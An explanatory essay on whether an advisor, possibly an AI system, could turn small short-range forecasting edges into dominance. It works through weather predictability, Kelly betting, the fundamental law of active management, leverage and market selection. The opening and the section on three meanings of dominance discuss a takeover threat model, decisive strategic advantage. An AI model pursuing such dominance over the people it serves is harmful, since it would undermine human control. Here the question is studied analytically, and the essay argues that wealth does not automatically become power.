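# Can small short-range predictive edges compound into long-run dominance?

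## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

A forecaster who is right only slightly more often than chance can still grow rich by betting very often and reinvesting the winnings. Some trading firms have done this for decades with forecasts of the next few seconds or days. The best known is Renaissance Technologies, an American company whose Medallion fund has earned far more than the stock market since the late 1980s. Forecasts of distant events have a much poorer record, and in some systems no amount of skill can prevent them from failing.

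The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that superior intelligence brings diminishing returns as plans reach further ahead. If nobody can forecast distant events, can an advisor still make its user dominant by repeatedly predicting the near future slightly better than rivals do? An advisor here means a person or AI system that answers questions and recommends actions but leaves others to act. The answer depends on how small advantages accumulate, on what stops them accumulating, and, to a surprising degree, on what "dominant" means.

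### Why forecast skill falls with distance

The prediction horizon is how far ahead a forecast reaches. Weather is the clearest example of why forecasting skill falls as the horizon grows, because meteorologists have measured this decline for decades.

The atmosphere is chaotic, meaning that two states too similar for any instrument to tell apart will eventually develop into quite different weather. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found this behaviour in a small set of equations in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), and his *Climatic Predictability* (1975) describes how it degrades a forecast. Weather models cannot resolve the smallest motions of the air, and errors at that scale reach full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so, they have put the larger-scale forecast, such as the temperature in one city, out by about one degree. The error then doubles roughly every three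 days. At that rate, a forecast that is one degree out on day one would be two degrees out on day four, four on day seven and eight on day ten. The growth slows as errors become large, and it stops when the forecast is no better than choosing a realistic day's weather at random. Lorenz put the absolute limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at a few weeks.

When errors grow exponentially, measuring the starting state more accurately extends a forecast only slowly. If the starting error is $e$, a random guess has error $E$, and errors double every three days, the forecast becomes no better than a random guess after roughly $3\log_2(E/e)$ days. Halving the starting error adds three days, so adding thirty days requires a starting error about a thousand times smaller. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* recounts a stronger claim by Lorenz, that in some systems the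 forecast fails within a fixed time, however small the starting error.

Actual weather forecasts follow this pattern. *How Reliable Are Weather Forecasts?*, a page for schools from the American weather and ocean agency NOAA, says a five-day forecast is right about 90 percent of the time, a seven-day forecast about 80 percent, and a ten-day forecast about half the time. Forecasts have improved slowly. The meteorologist Cliff Mass recalls in *How Far into the Future Do Weather Prediction Models Have Skill?* (2026) that thirty years ago responsible forecasters did not take forecasts beyond four or five days seriously. Mass counts a forecast as useful while the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal stays above roughly 0.6. By that measure, the main American model is now useful to eight days, the average of many American runs to ten, and the European forecasts to eleven,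 and machine learning adds about one more day. Satellites covering the whole planet and an enormous growth in computing have together added about a week to the range of useful forecasts.

Researchers still dispute where the limit lies. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) searched for the starting conditions that would have given GraphCast, an AI weather model, its best forecasts for dates in 2020. With those conditions, the forecasts stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days. But the search used the weather that followed, so the result shows that such starting conditions exist and leaves open whether a forecaster could find them in time. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that tiny errors do not grow explosively in AI weather models as they do in physics-based models,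 and they trace this to training data that leaves out fast, small-scale motions. The version of Pangu-Weather, another AI model, that advances 24 hours at a step stayed skilful for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version that advances one hour at a step. Ignoring fine detail can evidently help a forecaster, though here the forecasts still stayed skilful for only about nine days.

The decay affects forecasts of the detailed sequence of events. Nobody can predict in January the temperature on a given afternoon in June. But some statements about the far future remain safe, such as that summer will be warmer than winter. Lorenz remarked that one can make an excellent forecast a century ahead by predicting that the next ice age will not have begun. Slowly changing conditions such as sea surface temperature also carry some information about the coming season.

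Short-range forecasts, however, can always be renewed. *Data assimilation*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), describes a cycle in which forecasters compare the previous short forecast with new observations, correct their estimate of the atmosphere's current state, and start a new forecast. About 60 million usable observations a day feed this cycle, according to Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues in *From space to forecast*, and without the cycle, forecasts would soon be little better than the local climate average. A farmer who asks every morning about the next three days will therefore keep getting good answers, although no forecast made today is of much use for the weather on a particular day next month. A trader who makes a short forecast, acts on it, watches the new prices and forecasts again is in the same position.

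### The trading terms

An edge is the amount by which a forecaster's bets pay more, on average, than they cost. Suppose a gambler repeatedly bets one dollar at even odds and is right 51 times in 100. Per hundred bets she wins 51 dollars and loses 49, so her edge is two cents on the dollar. If the bookmaker charges two cents a bet, the edge is gone. An edge also depends on the sizes of the wins and losses. Someone who wins one dollar nine times out of ten and loses ten dollars the tenth time loses ten cents a bet on average.

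Compounding means staking past winnings along with the original money, so that gains earn further gains. Suppose a trader makes 0.1 percent on each of the 252 days in a trading year. If she trades the same sum each day and sets the profits aside, she is up 25 percent after one year and has about three and a half times her starting money after ten. If she reinvests the profits every day, she is up 29 percent after one year and has about twelve times her starting money after ten. Real edges also have losing days, which make the calculation considerably more complicated.

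Leverage is holding positions larger than one's own capital, by borrowing or through derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. With 100 dollars of her own and 400 borrowed, a trader can buy 500 dollars' worth of shares. If the shares rise one percent, she earns five percent on her own money, before interest, and if they fall 20 percent, she loses all of it. Leverage attracts traders with small edges because each position would otherwise earn too little to be worth the trouble.

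A hedge fund pools investors' money and trades with it more freely than a mutual fund may. The *Investor Bulletin* on hedge funds from the SEC, the American securities regulator, lists leverage and short-selling (selling a security one does not own, hoping to buy it later for less) among their usual methods. Managers typically take 1 to 2 percent of the assets each year and 20 percent of the profit. Investors therefore receive a different return from the one the fund earns by trading, and comparisons between funds are misleading when they mix the two.

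Quantitative traders use statistical models fitted to past data to decide what to buy and sell. They may hold a position for months or for less than a second. High-frequency trading is the fastest form. It has no legal definition in the United States, but the Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading*, a 2016 briefing for members of Congress, describes it as trading in which computers execute orders within microseconds or milliseconds to make a small profit on each trade. One common form is market making. The firm offers to buy a share at $10.00 and to sell it at $10.01, and earns the cent if traders accept both offers before the price moves against it. It needs to forecast only the next moment or so. The briefing adds that some high-frequency strategies reportedly made money on only 51 percent of their trades but could still be profitable because firms repeated them hundreds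 or thousands of times a day.

The same briefing put high-frequency trading at roughly 55 percent of American share trading by volume. Japan has required such firms to register since 2018, and its Financial Services Agency (2025) counted 53 of them at the end of 2024. High-speed traders made up 33 to 38 percent of share trading by value on the Tokyo Stock Exchange in every month of 2023 and 2024.

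### Three meanings of dominance

Doing a third of the trading in Tokyo may be dominance of a kind, but a firm's share of trading is a poor guide to how much it ends up owning. A firm that buys and sells the same stock a thousand times a day may own almost nothing at the close. We therefore need to distinguish three meanings of "dominance".

*Growing faster than rivals* is the weakest sense of dominance. A growth rate here is the average change per year in the logarithm of wealth. The logarithm suits money that compounds because it turns repeated multiplication into addition. A fund can outgrow every competitor for thirty years and remain small if it started small or pays its profits out to its owners.

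*Holding most of the wealth in one market* requires much more. Suppose a forecaster starts with 1 percent of the money in a market, everyone else has the other 99 percent, and her growth rate exceeds theirs by 0.05 a year, or about five percent. To own half, she must multiply her wealth relative to theirs by 99, which takes $\ln(99)/0.05$, or about 92 years. With a lead of 0.20 a year, it takes about 23. Both figures assume that she withdraws nothing and that her lead stays the same as her share grows to half the market. The results depend mostly on the second assumption, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

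A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all opposition. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), where it refers to technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. How large the lead must be depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that the power to destroy a society may be far from enough to dominate it.

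Wealth does not automatically become an advantage of this last kind. Someone who owned most of the shares listed in Tokyo would hold them as entries in registers that other people keep, under laws that other people write and enforce, and the Japanese state could tax or confiscate them all. Money can buy influence over those people, and enough money might buy a great deal of it. But others would oppose that further step, its outcome would be uncertain, and evidence about trading profits does not show that it would succeed. An argument that moves from a fund's returns to control of society changes the meaning of "dominance" at least once, and probably twice.

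### Why trading firms are the usual test case

Trading suits the question because the bets are frequent and the results come quickly. A small edge is very hard to tell from luck. Over $n$ independent even-odds bets, chance alone makes the share of wins vary around one half with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. For a true success rate of 51 percent to be two standard deviations above one half, $n$ has to be about 10,000. A firm that makes a thousand independent bets a day reaches that number in ten days, while an advisor who makes one recommendation a week would need 192 years.

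The records are also long. Some firms have traded this way for decades, through several crashes, and an accountant can check how much money each trade made or lost. Few other professions that depend on prediction produce comparable records. A political consultant may work on a dozen elections in a career, and nobody can say how the candidates would have done without the advice.

Trading is a convenient test because it is scored quickly, but that also makes it unrepresentative. Barak and Edelman class choosing stocks for next week as a short-term goal. They contrast it with the strategy of a company or a country, which they think nobody can assess with confidence until it has been carried out. A trader who is wrong usually finds out soon, knows how much money was lost, and can change the model before the next bet. A company that builds a factory abroad, or a government that reorganises its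 schools, waits years for a result, gets only one, and even then cannot be sure what caused it. Leaders could not tell from such results whether their advisor had a small edge or none.

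## How small edges add up and compound

Suppose a trader makes even-money bets and wins 50.75 percent of them, the success rate that one of Renaissance's leaders reportedly gave for the Medallion fund. Her edge is then an average profit of 1.5 cents per dollar bet. The value of that edge depends on how many bets she makes, how much she stakes on each, and whether the bets tend to win and lose together.

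### Staking the same amount every time

If she stakes one dollar on each of $n$ independent bets, her expected profit is $0.015n$ dollars, and the typical swing from luck (one standard deviation) is about $\sqrt{n}$ dollars. Making a hundred times as many bets therefore multiplies her expected profit by 100 but the typical swing by only 10.

| Bets | Expected profit (dollars) | Standard deviation (dollars) | Chance of being ahead |
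|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50 | 10 | 56% |
| 10,000 | 150 | 100 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 1,500 | 316 | over 99.99% |

The 56 percent counts half of the ties as wins. After 100 bets, she is ahead 52 percent of the time, tied 8 percent and behind 40 percent. After 100,000 bets, her chance of being behind is about one in a million.

By the law of large numbers, the share of bets she wins approaches 50.75 percent as she makes more bets. Her profit in dollars becomes harder to predict because its standard deviation keeps growing, but the standard deviation grows more slowly than her expected profit.

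Casinos also make money by repeating a small edge many times. Ronald Kahn, an investment researcher at the asset manager BlackRock, gives an example in *The Future of Investment Management* (2018). On an American roulette wheel, a casino wins 20 times in 38 against players who bet on even numbers. If the players bet 2.5 million dollars on a single spin, the casino has a 47 percent chance of losing that amount. If they instead bet 25 dollars on each of 100,000 spins, the casino's expected return is still about 5 percent, but the standard deviation of that return falls from 99.9 percent to 0.32 percent, which makes its income almost certain.

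### The Kelly criterion

A trader who reinvests her winnings must also decide what fraction of her wealth to stake each time. If she stakes everything on every bet, she will almost certainly lose it all within ten bets, even though each dollar staked returns 1.015 dollars on average. She keeps any money only if she wins all ten, which happens about once in 880 attempts. Her average wealth after ten bets is still 1.16 times what she started with, because those rare wins leave her with 1,024 times her starting money.

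John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, found a better rule while working on a problem about telephone lines. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who gets baseball results over a private wire before the bookmakers do. The wire is noisy, so some of the results are wrong, and the gambler has to decide how much to bet on each.

Let the gambler stake a fraction $f$ of his current wealth every time, at even odds. A win multiplies his wealth by $1+f$ and a loss multiplies it by $1-f$. After $n$ bets, with $S$ wins and $F$ losses, wealth has gone from $W_0$ to

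$$W_n = W_0(1+f)^S(1-f)^F.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $n$ gives the growth rate per bet:

$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{W_n}{W_0} = \frac{S}{n}\ln(1+f) + \frac{F}{n}\ln(1-f).$$

By the law of large numbers, $S/n$ approaches the probability of winning, $p$, and $F/n$ approaches the probability of losing, $q = 1-p$. The long-run growth rate is therefore

$$g(f) = p\ln(1+f) + q\ln(1-f).$$

The expected log growth rate is highest where its slope, $p/(1+f) - q/(1-f)$, is zero, which gives $f^* = p - q$. This is the Kelly criterion for an even-money bet, where the fraction of your wealth to stake equals your edge.

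With $p = 0.5075$, the Kelly stake is 1.5 percent of wealth, and the formula gives a growth rate of about 0.00011, or 0.011 percent, per bet. Dividing $\ln 2$ by that rate shows that she needs roughly 6,200 successive bets to double her money. That would take about 118 years at one bet a week, or just over six days at a thousand bets a day if each settles before she sizes the next.

For small edges, the highest achievable growth rate is very nearly half the square of the edge. A trader with half the edge can therefore grow their capital only a quarter as fast, and small improvements in accuracy raise growth more than proportionally.

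Kelly was mainly interested in what this implied about information. The gambler's best possible growth rate, measured in doublings per game, equals the number of bits the wire carries per game. The mathematician Claude Shannon had defined the bit as a unit for communication channels. A perfect wire carries one bit per game and doubles the gambler's money each time. A wire that is right 50.75 percent of the time carries about one six-thousandth of a bit per game, so doubling the money takes about 6,000 games on average.

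Kelly chose the logarithm because it lets the law of large numbers apply to wealth that compounds, not because of how much anyone enjoys money. His criterion is for people who can reinvest their profits and choose the size of their bets. He gave the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but forbids him to reinvest the winnings. The criterion would be wrong for that gambler, who should put the whole dollar on whichever bet has the highest expected return.

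Kelly had compared his rule only with others that always respond to the same tip with the same stake. In 1961 the statistician Leo Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, extended the comparison to any strategy, including those that change with past results. He proved that if a rival strategy does not come to resemble Kelly's, the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to the rival's grows without limit. The Kelly bettor's expected time to reach a large enough target is also within a fixed number of bets of the shortest possible. *Optimal strategies for repeated games* adds that after any number of bets, even one, the expected ratio of a rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's is at most one. A bettor needs only the odds and probabilities of the next bet to follow Kelly's rule.

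However, the long run can be very long. The mathematician Edward Thorp used Kelly's rule to bet at blackjack in the 1960s and later to run a hedge fund. His paper *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (2006) compares a bettor who stakes the Kelly amount with one who stakes half as much. With a 2 percent edge, the Kelly bettor leads by only half a standard deviation after 10,000 bets. With the 1.5 percent edge, by the same calculation, the Kelly bettor needs about 280,000 bets to be 98 percent likely to be ahead.

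### Staking too much

Anyone who stakes more than the Kelly amount takes more risk for slower growth. For small stakes, the growth rate is close to $mf - f^2/2$, where $m$ is the edge and $f$ is the fraction of capital staked. The first term is the expected gain, and the second is the reduction in growth from volatility, which arises because recovering from a loss takes a larger percentage gain. A 50 percent loss, for example, takes a 100 percent gain to recover. Since this reduction grows with the square of the stake, it overtakes the expected gain at about twice the Kelly stake.

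The table gives the results of 10,000 successive bets at the 50.75 percent success rate. The median is the outcome that half of all bettors would beat.

| Stake (share of wealth) | Median final wealth | Average final wealth | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75% | 2.3 times the start | 3.1 times | 87% |
| 1.5% (Kelly) | 3.1 times | 9.5 times | 77% |
| 3% | 1.0 times | 90 times | 50% |
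| 5% | 0.007 times | 1,800 times | 16% |

A trader with a real edge who stakes 3 percent of her wealth on each of 10,000 bets is as likely to lose money as to make it. If she stakes 5 percent, she will probably lose more than 99 percent of her wealth. Average wealth still rises with the stake, because a few extremely lucky bettors end up with almost all the money. Judging strategies by average wealth would therefore favor those that ruin most of the people who use them.

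The Kelly bettor is ahead only 77 percent of the time after 10,000 bets, while the trader who always stakes one dollar is ahead 93 percent of the time with the same bets. The difference is again the cost of volatility. To break even, she has to win 50.375 percent of her bets with Kelly stakes, halfway between her true success rate and the 50 percent she needs with equal stakes.

### Many weak forecasts or a few strong ones

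Most investors hold many positions at the same time and care about their profit in relation to their risk. Their usual measure is the information ratio, the amount by which a manager expects to beat a benchmark in a year divided by the standard deviation of that amount. In 1989 Richard Grinold, Kahn's co-author and mentor, broke this ratio into two parts, in what he called the fundamental law of active management:

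$$\text{information ratio} = \text{information coefficient} \times \sqrt{\text{breadth}}.$$

The information coefficient measures skill as the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. Breadth is the number of independent bets in a year. The formula restates the arithmetic of equal stakes, because for even-money bets the information coefficient equals the edge. With an edge of 0.015, 10,000 bets a year give an information ratio of $0.015 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1.5$, the same 1.5 standard deviations that put the trader ahead 93 percent of the time.

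Even excellent investors have tiny information coefficients. Kahn calls 0.05 good and 0.10 great. Under his assumptions, an investor with a coefficient of 0.05 correctly predicts the direction of a stock's relative return 51.6 percent of the time, and one with a coefficient of 0.10 does so 53.2 percent of the time.

Suppose one forecaster makes four independent yes-or-no forecasts a year, at even odds, and is right 75 percent of the time, which takes exceptional skill. Her information coefficient is 0.5 and her information ratio is $0.5 \times \sqrt{4} = 1$. A second forecaster is right 50.75 percent of the time and makes 20 independent bets, also at even odds, on each of 252 trading days. Her information coefficient is only 0.015, but her information ratio is $0.015 \times \sqrt{5040}$, or about 1.07. She does slightly better with almost no edge on any single bet because she makes 5,040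 bets a year.

Kahn makes a similar comparison with more ordinary figures. He adds a third factor, the transfer coefficient, which measures how much of a forecast the manager can use after costs and restrictions on holdings. A stock picker with an information coefficient of 0.05 who reviews 500 stocks every quarter makes 2,000 bets a year. With a transfer coefficient of 0.35, her information ratio is 0.78, enough to put her in the top quarter of managers. A market timer who forecasts the whole market once a quarter has an information ratio of only 0.12, even though his information coefficient is twice hers, at 0.10, and his transfer coefficient is higher, at 0.6.

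Breadth is easy to overstate because it counts new pieces of information, not trades. Kahn imagines a manager who follows 300 stocks and each week learns something new about 12 of them. Her breadth is 12 times 52, or 624. If she rebalanced all 300 positions every week, she would make 15,600 decisions a year but still have only 624 independent bets.

The law also connects to compounding. As Thorp shows, an investor who stakes the Kelly amount grows, over and above the interest rate, at half the square of her ratio of expected excess return to risk. Put Grinold's formula into that, treating the information ratio as this ratio, and the best possible growth rate per year is

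$$g^* = \tfrac{1}{2} \times (\text{information coefficient})^2 \times \text{breadth}.$$

So growth rises in direct proportion to the number of independent bets. By this formula, a firm with an edge of 0.015 that made 1,000 independent bets a day would have a breadth of 252,000 and an annual growth rate of about 28, which would multiply its money roughly two trillion times in a year. No firm has grown anywhere near that fast. The algebra is right, so some of the formula's assumptions must be badly wrong in practice, and independence fails most easily.

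### What correlation does to breadth

If bets tend to win and lose together, adding more of them does little to reduce risk. Suppose $N$ bets of equal size each have a variance of 1, and every pair has a correlation of $\rho$. Their total has a variance of $N + N(N-1)\rho$. The second term comes from the pairs, and there are so many pairs that a minute correlation is enough for it to take over. In their ratio of profit to risk, the $N$ bets are worth only

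$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones.

With 100,000 bets and a correlation of 0.001, the formula gives the equivalent of about 990 independent bets. The information ratio falls from 4.7 to 0.47, and the trader's chance of being ahead falls from near certainty to about 68 percent. She cannot make up the difference by placing more bets, because a million bets with the same correlation are equivalent to 999 independent ones, and the limit for any number of bets is $1/\rho$, or 1,000.

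A correlation of 0.001 is also nearly impossible to detect directly. She would need about four million joint observations of a single pair of bets to distinguish it from zero at two standard deviations. She is more likely to discover it when many of her positions lose money in the same week.

Correlation can come from the market, as when most shares fall together, or from the forecaster, whose single model may be wrong about thousands of shares at once. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* addresses the second source by considering how steady a manager's skill is. It proposes estimating the information ratio as the average information coefficient divided by the standard deviation of that coefficient over time. If a trader's monthly coefficient averages 0.015 and her true skill has a standard deviation of 0.015 from month to month, her monthly ratio cannot exceed one, however many bets she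 makes.

A formula with one correlation for every pair oversimplifies real portfolios. Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, points out that earlier versions of the law offered no way to calculate the breadth of a realistic portfolio, and proposes a new version. The square root of breadth therefore helps explain why frequent betting is useful, but it is a poor guide to how much a given fund will make.

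Traders reduce the risk from correlated positions by hedging, which means adding a position that should lose when another gains. Thorp describes a trade from 1983, when the telephone company AT&T was being broken up. His partnership bought $330 million of the old company's shares and sold short $332.5 million of shares in the new AT&T and the seven regional companies that were to replace it. Both sides represented the same businesses, so market-wide movements nearly cancelled, leaving the small difference in price between them. When risks cancel like this, the Kelly stake can be very large.

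### Why weak forecasts call for leverage

The Kelly rule for coin tosses has a counterpart for investments that can gain or lose any amount. If a position has expected return $m$ and variance $s^2$ over some short period, and the trader holds $f$ times her wealth in it, her growth rate is approximately

$$g(f) = fm - \tfrac{1}{2}f^2s^2,$$

leaving interest aside. This is greatest at $f^* = m/s^2$, the expected return divided by the variance. An even-money bet with an edge of 0.015 has a variance of almost exactly 1, so the formula returns the familiar 1.5 percent. Shares rarely lose their entire value overnight. Their variance is far smaller, and $f^*$ can easily exceed one, in which case the trader should borrow.

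In Kahn's account, a forecast's expected return is the information coefficient times the volatility times the strength of the signal. For a share whose daily return has a standard deviation of 2 percent, a coefficient of 0.015 and an ordinary signal strength of 1 give a trader an expected return of 0.03 percent a day. If she spreads her money over 100 such positions, hedged so that they are independent, she still expects 0.03 percent a day, but the standard deviation of her daily return drops from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. Without borrowing, she would make about 8 percent a year. With positions worth five times her capital, she would make about 44 percent a year before interest, and the standard deviation of her daily return would be only 1 percent.

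Diversification removes most of the risk but leaves the return as small as before, so the trader uses leverage to take on more risk for a higher return. A trader relying on a single strong forecast can't do this, because the risk is already as large as most people can bear.

The formula gives a position of 75 times her capital, far more than five times, and at that leverage a portfolio loss of 1.33 percent would wipe her out. Suppose also that each pair of positions has a correlation of 0.01, which is too small for her to notice. The true variance is then twice what she thinks, and the right leverage is about 38. By holding 75 she is staking double the Kelly amount, so her growth rate is almost zero even though her edge is real.

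Borrowing also costs money. For the American stock market, Thorp assumes an expected return of 11 percent a year, a standard deviation of 15 percent and interest of 6 percent. The Kelly investor should then hold shares worth 2.2 times her capital, which would grow at 11.6 percent a year compared with 9.9 percent without borrowing. If she has to pay 8 percent interest, the best leverage drops to 1.33 and growth to 10.0 percent, barely above the 9.9 percent she would get without borrowing. Thorp also warns that the formula assumes prices move smoothly. In October 1987 the main American share index fell 23 percent in one day, too quickly for anyone to reduce a leveraged position in time.

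### Samuelson's objection

Paul Samuelson argued for decades that people should not adopt Kelly's rule merely because it maximises growth. In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), he granted that as the number of plays increases, the Kelly bettor becomes almost certain to end up richer than someone using a different strategy, but he denied that this made Kelly's rule better for him. In a long run of bets, bad outcomes become rarer but can also become worse, and a person may reasonably care about how bad they are. *Risk and Uncertainty*, his earlier paper on what he called a fallacy of large numbers, makes a related point about repeating a bet of fixed size. If losing $100 hurts, losing $10,000 must hurt too, and repeating a $100 bet a hundred times makes that larger loss possible, however improbable.

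Two results reported by Thorp illustrate the objection. Someone who bets the full Kelly amount has a two-thirds chance of doubling her money before she halves it. If halving her wealth is twice as painful to her as doubling it is pleasant, the two-thirds chance of doubling and the one-third chance of halving cancel exactly. Full Kelly betting on a favourable game is then worth nothing to her, even after a million bets. If she stakes half as much, her chance of doubling before halving rises to eight-ninths, and the game becomes well worth playing.

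The finance professor William Ziemba, who writes that he taught the Kelly approach to Renaissance's founder Jim Simons in 1992, answers Samuelson point by point in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (2016). He concedes that the objections are theoretically correct and supports one of them with a simulation. A bettor starts with 1,000 dollars and makes 700 independent bets at various odds, each with a 14 percent edge, which is very large by the standards of finance. In 1,000 simulated runs, the median Kelly bettor finished with about 17,000 dollars, and 166 finished with more than 100,000 dollars. But 130 did not finish ahead, and the unluckiest had 18 dollars left. For bettors who staked half the Kelly amount, the median was about 8,000 dollars, only 46 did not finish ahead, and the unluckiest had 145 dollars left.

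Ziemba's defence rests partly on the economist Harry Markowitz, who argued that a growth-maximising investor will, with probability one, eventually overtake an investor with a different fixed portfolio and stay ahead forever. Markowitz thought it fair to call this doing better in the long run, but accepted that it does not determine what a person with a finite life and bills to pay should do.

Kelly and Breiman asked who ends up with the most money, while Samuelson asked how much risk a person should accept. Samuelson was right that no theorem about growth can settle his question. Kelly and Breiman's result is more relevant to whether small edges can make their owner dominant, but Samuelson's objection still matters because the owner has to be willing to live through the losses. A full Kelly bettor has an even chance of seeing her wealth fall to half its starting value at some point, and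 many clients would dismiss an advisor long before that.

### When the edge itself is uncertain

Even a trader who cares only about growth has a more practical reason to bet less than Kelly recommends, because the formula requires her true edge and she has only an estimate. If she wins 50.75 percent of 10,000 bets, her measured edge is 1.5 percent, but the standard error is one percentage point. Her true edge could plausibly be anywhere from minus 0.5 to 3.5 percent. She would need about 71,000 bets to be reasonably confident that it is at least half of what she measured.

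Staking too much does more harm than staking too little. Suppose the true edge is half her estimate. If she stakes the full Kelly amount for her estimate, she stakes twice the correct amount, and her growth rate is zero. Half that stake would be correct. If her estimate was right, staking half reduces her growth rate by only a quarter. Thorp therefore recommends staking between half and all of the Kelly amount, and reports that most gamblers and investors he knew strongly preferred something near half. Half Kelly also reduces the chance of ever falling to half one's starting wealth from one in two to one in eight.

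Estimates of an edge are also more likely to be too high than too low, because traders choose strategies that did well in the past. Kahn calculates that someone who tests 20 worthless strategies on historical data has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one that looks statistically significant. Thorp adds that markets change, and that a successful system attracts money that reduces its returns.

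The same uncertainty weakens the advice to seek more breadth. Michaud, Esch and Michaud, in *Estimation Error and the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, object that the law ignores estimation error. Using simulations, they argue that steps it appears to recommend, such as adding securities, adding forecasting factors or trading more often, are often unreliable and can be self-defeating. Each new position adds another estimate that may be wrong, and a computer searching for the best portfolio will favour the positions whose returns are most overestimated.

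Thorp's record suggests that the method works when the person using it is careful. Over the twenty-eight and a half years to May 1998, his partnership and its successors grew about 20 percent a year, with a standard deviation of about 6 percent. At that rate, $10,000 would have become about $1.8 million before tax. He estimates that he made 1.25 million separate bets in that time, or about 44,000 a year, with an average size of $65,000. If the bets had all been independent, an information coefficient of under 0.02 would have been enough to produce that ratio of return to risk. Some of them must have been correlated, so his skill on each bet was presumably greater.

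Even so, he was far below the theoretical limit. With interest at 6 percent, applying the continuous Kelly formula to his results would have given positions almost forty times as large as the ones he held. Lenders would not have financed them, and a single jump in prices could have ruined him. He probably could not have found forty times as many good trades at the same prices, either.

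## When the better forecaster ends up with all the wealth

Kelly's gambler bets against a bookmaker with unlimited money and fixed odds. A trader in a market wins her money from other traders, whose wealth is limited, and as she grows richer her bets push prices toward her beliefs. Economists call this shift of wealth from worse forecasters to better ones market selection. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that competition would favour firms that behaved as if they were maximising profit. In 1964 Paul Cootner applied the same reasoning to shares, arguing that people who forecast prices better than average would accumulate wealth and their forecasts would carry more and more weight. Economists long believed this without checking it formally, according to Lawrence Blume and David Easley's *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008). Blume and Easley proved it in 1992 for a market in which everyone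 saves at the same rate.

### Wealth shares and Bayes' rule

The simplest version has one yes-or-no event per round. One contract pays a dollar if the event happens and the other pays a dollar if it does not, so their prices add up to a dollar. This market is complete, meaning that traders can bet on each possible outcome separately. Every trader follows the Kelly rule, which here means dividing all her wealth between the two contracts in proportion to the probabilities she assigns. A trader who thinks the event is 60 percent likely puts 60 percent of her money on yes and 40 percent on no, whatever the prices. The two holdings largely cancel, leaving a net bet that grows as the yes price moves away from 60 cents.

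Let trader $i$ hold a share $w_i$ of all the money and believe that the event has probability $p_i$. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show that supply meets demand when the price of the yes contract is the average belief, weighted by wealth:

$$p_m = \sum_i w_i p_i.$$

If the event happens, the trader's share of the money becomes

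$$w_i' = w_i\,\frac{p_i}{p_m},$$

and if it does not, her share becomes $w_i(1-p_i)/(1-p_m)$.

Suppose two traders each start with half the money. The first believes an event has a 60 percent chance of happening, the second believes it has a 50 percent chance, and the price is 55 cents. If the event happens, the first trader's share of the money rises to $0.5 \times 0.60/0.55$, or 54.5 percent. If it doesn't, her share falls to $0.5 \times 0.40/0.45$, or 44.4 percent.

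A statistician weighing two hypotheses does the same calculation. Under Bayes' rule, she multiplies her confidence in each hypothesis by the probability it gave to what actually happened, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose she starts equally confident in two hypotheses, one giving an event a 60 percent chance and the other 50 percent. If the event happens, her confidence in the first rises to 54.5 percent. A trader's share of the wealth therefore always equals the confidence a Bayesian would have in that trader's forecast if her starting confidences matched the original wealth shares.

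In a simulation, Beygelzimer and colleagues gave 100 Kelly bettors equal starting wealth and random beliefs that never changed. After 15 rounds, in 10 of which the event had happened, wealth was distributed across beliefs almost exactly as Bayes' rule would distribute confidence. Over 150 rounds, the price closely followed the observed frequency of the event, only because wealth moved between bettors with different beliefs.

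### How fast the money moves

When two traders' shares are divided by each other, the price cancels. Each event multiplies the ratio of their wealth by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, take logarithms and apply the law of large numbers, which gives the average rate at which trader $n$ gains on trader $m$:

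$$\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{w^n_T}{w^m_T} \;\to\; I_q(p^m) - I_q(p^n).$$

Here $q$ is the true probability, and $I_q(p)$ is the relative entropy, a measure of how far a belief $p$ is from the truth:

$$I_q(p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

It is zero when the belief is correct and positive otherwise. Because the price no longer appears in the formula, the better forecaster's lead in growth rate stays the same however much of the market she owns. The simple calculations of reaching half a market in 92 or 23 years relied on this constant lead.

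A trader with wrong beliefs can still end up with the wealth if everyone else's beliefs are more wrong. QuantEcon's online lecture *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* simulates two traders who each believe in a different probability distribution. A coin toss decides each round which of them is correct, so both are right half the time. But one of them gives very low odds to outcomes that happen fairly often, so his relative entropy is 0.281, compared with 0.073 for his rival. After 100 rounds, the rival held 92 percent of the wealth on average.

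### From 1 percent to 99 percent

Suppose an event has a true probability of 50.75 percent, as with the edge in the previous section. One trader knows this and starts with 1 percent of the money, while everyone else believes the probability is 50 percent. Her relative entropy is zero and theirs is 0.0001125, so the logarithm of the ratio of her wealth to theirs rises by 0.0001125 per event on average. For her share to grow from 1 percent to 99 percent, that ratio must rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801, whose logarithm is 9.19. Dividing 9.19 by 0.0001125 gives about 82,000 events.

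With one event a day, that takes 224 years. With a thousand a day, it takes 82 days.

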